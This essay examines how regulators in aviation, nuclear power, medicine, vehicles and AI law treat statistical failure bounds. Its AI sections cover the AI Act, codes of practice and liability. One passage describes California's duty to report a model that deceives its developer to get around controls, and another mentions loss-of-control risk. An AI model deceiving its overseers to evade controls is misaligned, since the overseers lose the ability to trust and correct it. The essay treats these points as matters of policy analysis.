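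The certified figure is therefore conditional, like the P(X | A) in a safety report. It is the chance that hardware failures combine to cause a catastrophe if the software is good enough, and it does not account for the chance that the software is not. Some FAA advice depends less on getting everything right beforehand. The FAA recommends considering protection mechanisms that detect errors while the software runs, because probabilistic approaches or analysis of the code alone may not be adequate.

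### Machine learning in aircraft

A trained neural network fits this system badly. Engineers can trace the few lines of code that run it, but its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Tests that exercise every line of code provide almost no evidence of how it will respond to an unfamiliar image.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Developers would define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, control the training process and verify the trained model on separate data. They would also give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises beyond its training data. This gives PAC guarantees a role in aviation that they never had for ordinary software. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. The FAA's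 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is more general. The FAA distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

Proving an error rate of one in a billion with a generalisation bound is at least as hard as demonstrating it by testing. If a network that recognises runways has a proven error rate of 1 in 1,000 images, the aircraft still needs another safeguard, such as an independent position check, to stop an error from causing an accident. Engineers can use the bound to work out how reliable that safeguard must be, provided its errors are unrelated to the network's.

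### Ceilings on claims in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators limit how reliable a company may claim a system to be. A reactor's protection system usually acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. The 2009 edition of the international standard IEC 61226 suggests that, for a single system with software of the highest quality, the claimed probability should be no lower than about 1 in 10,000. This figure covers everything from the sensors to the equipment that the system activates, and includes failures that disable all its redundant channels together. A stronger claim requires special justification.

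Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a similar limit on claims about common-cause failures. Under its safety assessment principles, the claimed probability of such a failure should generally be no lower than 1 in 100,000 per demand, which the regulator considers the lowest figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

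Unlike aviation's target, a ceiling of this kind limits how low a failure probability a manufacturer can claim. A manufacturer that calculates 1 in a billion for a computer-based protection system gets credit for only 1 in 10,000, because the regulator doubts that any argument about such a system can be reliable enough to support a lower figure. In effect, the ceiling allows for the chance that the argument is wrong, and setting it in advance means nobody has to estimate that chance for each case. The ceiling is also close to what testing can confirm. About 46,000 realistic demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per demand with 99% confidence, and a simulator can generate that many.

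The plant may need a more reliable shutdown than its operator can claim for any one system. Suppose a fault that requires a shutdown occurs once a year, and the plant's safety analysis allows one failed shutdown in ten million years. If a computer-based system is credited with failing on 1 in 10,000 demands, the plant needs a backup that fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the demands it faces when the first system has failed. A second copy of the same software would not help if a programming error had caused the first to fail. Regulators therefore want diversity, meaning a backup that works on a different principle, such as the simpler hardware system at Sizewell B.

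British regulators also examine the software itself. The developer must show "production excellence", which means good practice at every stage of development, and independent specialists must then build confidence in the finished product. Their work can include statistical testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts less weight on a numerical ceiling. Since 1993, its policy has required applicants to consider software errors that disable a whole digital protection system and to show that the plant could withstand the failure. In 2023, the commission widened the policy to let applicants use risk assessment to justify measures other than a diverse backup.

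### A trial for an autonomous eye test

Medical regulators come closest to approving a system on a statistical result. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI test for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

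The company fixed its thresholds before the trial. The test had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of patients without it (specificity). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, and specialists at a separate reading centre judged who had more than mild disease. The FDA's summary covers the 819 patients for whom both the software and the specialists gave a result.

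| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198, or 87% | 82% to 92% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621, or 90% | 87% to 92% |

Both results exceeded their thresholds, but only the specificity interval lies entirely above its threshold of 82.5%. The sensitivity interval extends below the 85% threshold, so the trial did not establish, at that level of confidence, that the true sensitivity is above 85%. Establishing this with the same observed sensitivity would have taken about four times as many patients with the disease.

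The authorisation doesn't guarantee that a patient who tests negative is free of the disease, since the test missed 25 of the 198 cases in the trial, or about one in eight. The chance that a result is correct also depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, where 24% of patients had it, 73% of referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same error rates would make only about 48% of referrals correct, and the test would miss the disease in 13 of every 1,000 patients. The FDA authorised the test only for this disease, in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it, and with a particular camera.

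An error rate that would be too high for an aircraft is acceptable here because many people with diabetes would otherwise go without the recommended eye examinations, the disease usually progresses slowly, and a test the following year may catch what this one missed. The rate is also high enough for a trial of ordinary size to measure, but the FDA did not rely on the trial alone. It attached special controls, including user training, evidence that users can operate the device correctly, warnings on the label and a procedure for assessing later changes.

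FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe planned modifications to an AI device in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data, report results with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Separate results matter because an average sensitivity of 87% could hide a much lower sensitivity in one group.

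### Automated vehicles

The EU has come closest to giving driverless cars a numerical target. Regulation 2022/1426, which set rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The European Commission based this limit on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

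Confirming a rate of at most one death per 10 million hours with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years to reach that total. The regulation therefore can't rely on demonstrating this rate before approval. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety analysis, audit its safety management system (how the company finds and controls risks), and run tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in use.

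The target equals aviation's limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, but a large car fleet would accumulate far more hours. Ten million cars driving for 300 hours a year would accumulate three billion hours and, at the permitted rate, cause about 300 deaths a year. Nobody could describe such deaths as "not expected in the life of the fleet", though society may accept them if human drivers would have killed more people.

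UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane, requires that an activated system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations, such as another car cutting in, the regulation describes how quickly a competent and careful human driver would brake, and the system has to avoid the crashes that this driver would avoid. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's processes and safety argument. Requirements for specific situations can reveal that a car handles one of them badly even if its average record is excellent, but only if somebody has thought to describe that situation.

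Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard in words rather than numbers. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer as a result. This standard is higher than the average driver's safety, because the average includes crashes caused by drunk, tired and reckless people. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't record which drivers were careful and competent. A bound can show that a vehicle meets the standard only after someone decides how much safer than average such a driver is.

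American manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance with federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not approve new models beforehand. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. States can also require permits, as California does. California imposed the ban on Waymo's freeway driving that Fortune reported in November 2026.

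### Who sets the number, and whether it is enough

| Field | Who sets the figure | What it limits | What else approval depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | regulators, from accident history | each catastrophic failure condition | no single point of failure, and disciplined development |
| Nuclear power | the plant's safety analysis sets the need, and regulators cap the claim | failures on demand of one system | a diverse backup and independent checks |
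| Medicine | the company, subject to FDA review | errors in a clinical trial | training, labelling and control of changes |
| Road vehicles in the EU | the Commission suggests it, and a manufacturer may justify another | deaths per hour of operation | audits, tests and reports from use |

No regulator in these fields has accepted a statistical bound alone as sufficient. The FDA relied on one most heavily, in a case where failures were common enough to count and a single failure was seldom irreversible. As failures become rarer and worse, regulators rely more on design rules, backups and scrutiny of the developer. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes two forms of this scrutiny. A standards-based approach, such as DO-178C, prescribes the developer's processes and documents, while a safety case gives the developer more choice of methods. AI developers would probably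 find safety cases easier to adopt, because standards like DO-178C are based on decades of experience with one kind of software, and no comparable experience exists for frontier models.

Who classifies a failure can matter as much as who sets the probability limit. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, Boeing rated an unintended activation of its new flight-control software, MCAS, as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would react correctly within seconds. That rating allowed a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per hour and did not rule out a single point of failure. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing could have met every numerical limit and still had an unsafe aircraft, because it had rated the failure's severity too low.

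The response to a breach depends on how quickly anyone can recognise it. A failure condition with a true probability of one in a billion per hour has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a fleet's first million hours, so one early accident is strong evidence that the certified claim was wrong. After the first MAX crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a fix. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one. It grounded them only after the second crash, in March 2019, for 20 months.

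One death in the first million hours of a driverless fleet would be much harder to interpret, since a fleet that met the EU's figure would have about a 10% chance of it. Road regulators tend to act on what they learn about the system or the company from an incident instead of waiting for a rate. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The state cited an unreasonable risk to the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the eye test, a single missed case is not evidence of a breach, because the authorised error rate already allows for some misses. Regulators could detect a fall in sensitivity only by comparing the test's results with a reliable second diagnosis for many patients.

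## What AI laws and codes ask of probabilistic evidence

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves companies to choose the failure probability they have to meet, whereas aviation regulators publish one for manufacturers. The Act's main safety requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, according to paragraph 8 of the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

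Because Article 9 requires thresholds to be "prior defined", a provider may not pick one after seeing the results. But the article gives no threshold, confidence level or sample size. Suppose a provider decides that its diagnostic tool must detect at least 95% of cases of a disease, and the tool detects 96 of 100 cases in testing. The 95% lower confidence limit on the true detection rate is only about 91%. The tool passes if the threshold applies to the test score and fails if it applies to the lower limit, and the article doesn't specify which.

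Paragraph 5 adds that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all precautions, must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Checking each hazard separately would not be enough, because ten hazards that each cause harm in 1 in 10,000 uses could together cause harm in as many as 1 in 1,000. The paragraph also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", so a provider that meets its own threshold may still have to make the system safer.

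A bound on ordinary use covers only part of what Article 9 requires. The thresholds in paragraph 8 relate to the system's intended purpose, but paragraph 2 also requires the provider to estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Who supplies the number

In most cases, the provider sets the threshold and decides whether the system meets it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers can usually assess their own compliance if they keep extensive technical documentation. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. National authorities monitor systems after release and can impose fines of millions of euros. None of these bodies has an official failure rate, so they can only judge whether the provider's threshold is reasonable.

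Technical standards could narrow that choice. Providers may choose to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If they do, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, or how a provider organises its work, so it does not set how often a system may fail.

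The standard closest to Article 9 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the European standards bodies circulated for comment in May, describes risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Germany's public consultation on the draft ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Work on a separate accuracy standard began only in August, as the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. An international draft from ISO/IEC describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It could help a provider measure a failure rate, but someone would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

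These delays are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and cites the late standards in its explanation. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is also drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline.

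The July amendment also created a ban that depends on probability but sets no numerical threshold. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market an AI system that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

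The preamble doesn't specify how often an output must occur to count as reproducible. If a request produces a banned image once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times will almost certainly see none, but a user who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. To show that its safeguards are adequate, a provider would therefore have to consider both the failure rate per attempt and how many attempts a determined user can make.

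### The value judgements behind an accuracy figure

Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system meets this requirement, and argue that all four involve value judgements. Their example is a program that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles.

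The provider has to choose a metric. One melanoma app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is rare. If two in 1,000 moles were cancerous, a program that always answered "no cancer" would match that figure. Accuracy also usually gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, although a missed cancer can kill.

If the provider uses several metrics, it must decide how to balance them. Suppose one program misses 10 cancers and raises 500 false alarms, while another misses 5 cancers and raises 1,500 false alarms. The second program is better only if a missed cancer is more than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The provider can't establish that ratio by testing. In some combined scores the ratio is only implicit in the formula, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately.

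The provider must also decide which patients the test set should represent. A test set can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still include very few black women, and the average result would then be weak evidence of how well the program works for them. The score may also overstate how well the program will do on new patients if photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data.

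Finally, the provider has to set the acceptance threshold. Human doctors seem a natural benchmark, but the provider still has to choose between an average doctor and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor. The provider also has to decide how much of the confidence interval must lie above the threshold.

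Once someone has made these choices, calculating the bound is ordinary statistics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work for systems as varied as those the Act covers, and they want providers to document their reasoning so that auditors can challenge it. Such documentation would expose careless choices, but two providers of similar tools could still defend very different failure rates.

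### A certificate with a publicly chosen limit

Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority, rather than the provider, sets the acceptable failure probability. The authority also defines the operational domain, including how much the inputs may vary. The developer or an independent assessor then tests the system as a black box and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. That probability can differ between uses, so the proposal doesn't require the uniform threshold that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reject.

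The test begins with RoMA, the method that estimates how often small random changes to an input cause a mistake. For a car's pedestrian detector, it works as follows:

1. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and make many copies with random changes such as glare or noise.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
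4. Use the bell curve to calculate the chance that a random change would push a wrong answer's score above a set level.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of photographs and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

Suppose a network's highest score for any wrong answer averages 0.20 across 1,000 altered copies of one photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network makes a mistake if that score reaches 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching it is about one in a billion. RoMA can therefore produce a very small probability from only 1,000 samples, none of which was a failure.

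The weakness is that the samples give almost no information about scores so far from the average. The highest of 1,000 scores from a bell curve is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average. A distribution with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom) would usually pass a bell-curve check on 1,000 samples, but the chance of a score more than six standard deviations above the average would be about 4 in 10 million. The calculated failure probability would be about 400 times too low.

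Hoeffding's inequality creates the opposite problem because it needs so much data. Levy and Perl write that a developer can use it to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence needs, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. At a million a second, that would take 73,000 years. With a million photographs, the margin added to the observed failure rate is about 0.15%, so even with no failures the certificate could not support a limit below about 1 in 660. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion tests without a failure to support the one-in-a-billion limit, which is far fewer but still impractical.

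The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much less demanding comparisons. On a network of 300 artificial neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates differed by less than 1% from an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This makes RoMA promising for estimating ordinary failure rates, but an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times a limit of one in a billion.

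Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often the car encounters it. They report no measured failure rate and call the example a "structured proof-of-concept", so it explains how a certificate would work but doesn't show that any braking system could qualify for one.

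The example also mixes units, because the test measures mistakes per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If a mistake on any one of them could cause a braking failure, the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. A real system might combine many images before braking, and engineers would then have to work out how often the mistakes coincide.

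gRoMA uses only photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so the bound also leaves out pedestrians the network misses in unaltered photographs. A network that missed 1 in 100 pedestrians in unaltered photographs could still receive a certificate for resistance to glare and noise.

A shift in conditions can also invalidate the certificate. Suppose glare affects 2% of driving hours and the permitted failure rate during glare is 20 per billion hours of glare. Glare then accounts for 0.4 failures per billion driving hours, out of a total allowance of one. In a sunnier region where glare affects 10% of driving hours, the same detector would have two glare failures per billion driving hours, twice the total allowance. Levy and Perl want a monitor to switch the car to a safe manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified domain, which works only if the monitor detects the change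 in time.

Levy and Perl's method excludes deliberate attacks because it follows aviation in treating failures as random events. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker who searches for a change that causes a mistake can find one in minutes, even if random changes would cause one only once in a billion tries. The certificate therefore can't support a claim about a public chatbot that people try to trick.

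One of the proposal's remedies for failed assumptions weakens its main advantage, which is that the authority fixes the domain before testing so that nobody can adapt the requirement to the result. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the assessor may narrow the domain until they do and certify only that part. Unless the authority approves the narrower domain and requires a fresh test, the developer could end up certifying only the easiest conditions.

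A publicly fixed limit doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could instead require a Clopper–Pearson bound on independently chosen test cases, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. Finding someone to choose the limit is harder. Levy and Perl want public deliberation first, then standards bodies to turn the agreed values into requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements, and the draft on risk management has so far confirmed this.

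### Tiers and frameworks for frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who sign it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

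Signatories to the Code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may do so in words, with a rating such as "moderate" or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or in numerical ranges. The Code doesn't require a confidence level or a bound.

For each of the four dangers, signatories must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A tier might begin where a model can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Signatories may include risk estimates in the definitions. They must explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risk is acceptable.

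The decision has to include a safety margin for errors in the assessment. Signatories must allow for the possibility that the model improves after testing, that the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 50% on a test, and earlier models gained about ten points after release through better tools, a developer might treat 40% as the limit. The margin serves a similar purpose to the allowance for a flawed argument in Ord and colleagues' formula, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

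California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the state doesn't set or approve those thresholds. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework.

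SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law quantifies the harm but sets no minimum probability for the risk to count as material, so developers could disagree about whether a one-in-1,000 chance qualifies.

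The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It specified no probability, so a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

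| Law or code | Probability of harm | Threshold | Required process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | provider estimates the risk, with no set limit | probabilistic, chosen by the provider before testing | risk management throughout the system's life |
| EU Code of Practice | signatory estimates it, in words or numbers | measurable tiers, mainly for capabilities, chosen by the signatory | assessment with a safety margin before going ahead |
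| California's SB 53 | no numerical estimate required | capability thresholds, chosen by the developer | publish a framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | no numerical estimate required | as in California | as in California |

A high-probability bound could serve as evidence under any of these, but none requires one.

### Whether to set a number for catastrophic harm

Supporters of numerical limits argue that people care about how likely a disaster is, which a capability threshold leaves out. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a rule that a model must not increase, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. Such a limit would apply whatever capability caused the risk, and would let society treat AI consistently with other dangers. A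 limit set in advance is also harder to relax when a competitor is about to release a rival model.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it. He cites the first nuclear test as a precedent. Before that test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the scientists in charge, later told the writer Pearl Buck that the project would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

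Critics reply that nobody can calculate such a probability for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), point out that there are no past cases of AI-caused extinction to count and no theory from which to derive the risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are well calibrated about events that almost never happen. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions.

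The two medians differ by a factor of eight, but both are more than 1,000 times Compton's limit, so someone who trusted either would conclude that AI as a whole exceeds it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that neither number deserves that trust. The tournament's question also covered all AI up to 2100, so the answers give little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

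A required number may also encourage developers to produce one that looks precise but has little evidence to support it. If the limit is one in a million and no test can measure the risk, a developer can claim to meet it by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards and assuming that the safeguards fail independently. A regulator could respond as nuclear regulators do, by refusing to credit any claimed probability below a certain value. But if that value were 1 in 10,000 and the limit one in a million, no model could qualify without a different kind of evidence.

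Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are still too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, since the public bears the risk. The Code of Practice follows part of this plan by requiring capability tiers and a justification for them, but signatories don't have to state the probability of harm they consider acceptable. Without that probability, an outsider can check whether a model has reached a tier but not whether the tier is strict enough.

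A numerical limit is easier to justify for harms that have already happened often. Insurers and police have records of fraud and cybercrime, so a developer can estimate a baseline and look for an increase. An estimate for an engineered pandemic would depend almost entirely on expert judgement, and a numerical limit would mostly make the experts' assumptions explicit.

### When the foreseen failure happens

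If a chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per request handles a billion requests a year, it can be expected to fail about 1,000 times. A harmful answer is therefore consistent with a correct bound on the failure probability. But the injured person can still sue for compensation, and whether the bound was correct will not decide the case.

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which helps in a dispute with a regulator but does not make the provider immune from claims by injured people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from a defective product even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

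A rare failure doesn't automatically make a product defective. People accept that some medicines have rare side effects, especially when the label warns of them. But a raised probability of failure can itself be a defect. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has a potential fault, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the patient's own device had the fault. A similar argument might apply to an AI model whose failure rate was well above what users could expect, because every copy shares the same weights.

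The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect if its own safety report estimates how often the failure occurs.

Negligence in American law usually depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose each of the chatbot's 1,000 yearly failures causes $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. A $2 million filter that prevented half of them would save $5 million, so a developer that left it out could be negligent even though it met its limit of one failure per million uses.

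American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. Legislators can make an exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law suits over medical devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. SB 53 contains no comparable protection for AI developers. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark, but a court or legislature would first have to adopt it.

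Written estimates can also count against a company. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. The court found evidence that Ford could have corrected the design cheaply but delayed after weighing lives against profits. Not measuring rare failures would be a poor way to avoid this problem under the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate risks and document the process. A better protection is a record showing that the developer looked for affordable ways to reduce the failure rate and used them.

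### What incident reports add

All four laws and codes include a duty to report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Signatories of the Code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours.

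Incident reports let authorities compare a developer's prediction with events, but only if they also know how often people used the system. Suppose a developer claims a failure probability of at most one in a billion per use and reports three failures. If the system was used 100 million times, the claim implies at most 0.1 expected failures, and the chance of three or more independent failures would be only about 1 in 6,500. The claim would almost certainly be false. If the system was used ten billion times, the claim allows for up to ten expected failures, so three would be consistent with it.

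The definitions also exclude most failures that do no harm. The draft European standard repeats the AI Act's list of serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a system often makes a dangerous mistake but has not yet caused any of these harms, its provider would have nothing to report. California's law includes one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

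Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor performance after release, which can reveal harmless failures too. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July amendment replaced a planned mandatory template for their monitoring plans with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. If that guidance recommended recording the number of uses and the number of failures of each kind, authorities could check a provider's threshold against those counts before anyone was seriously hurt.
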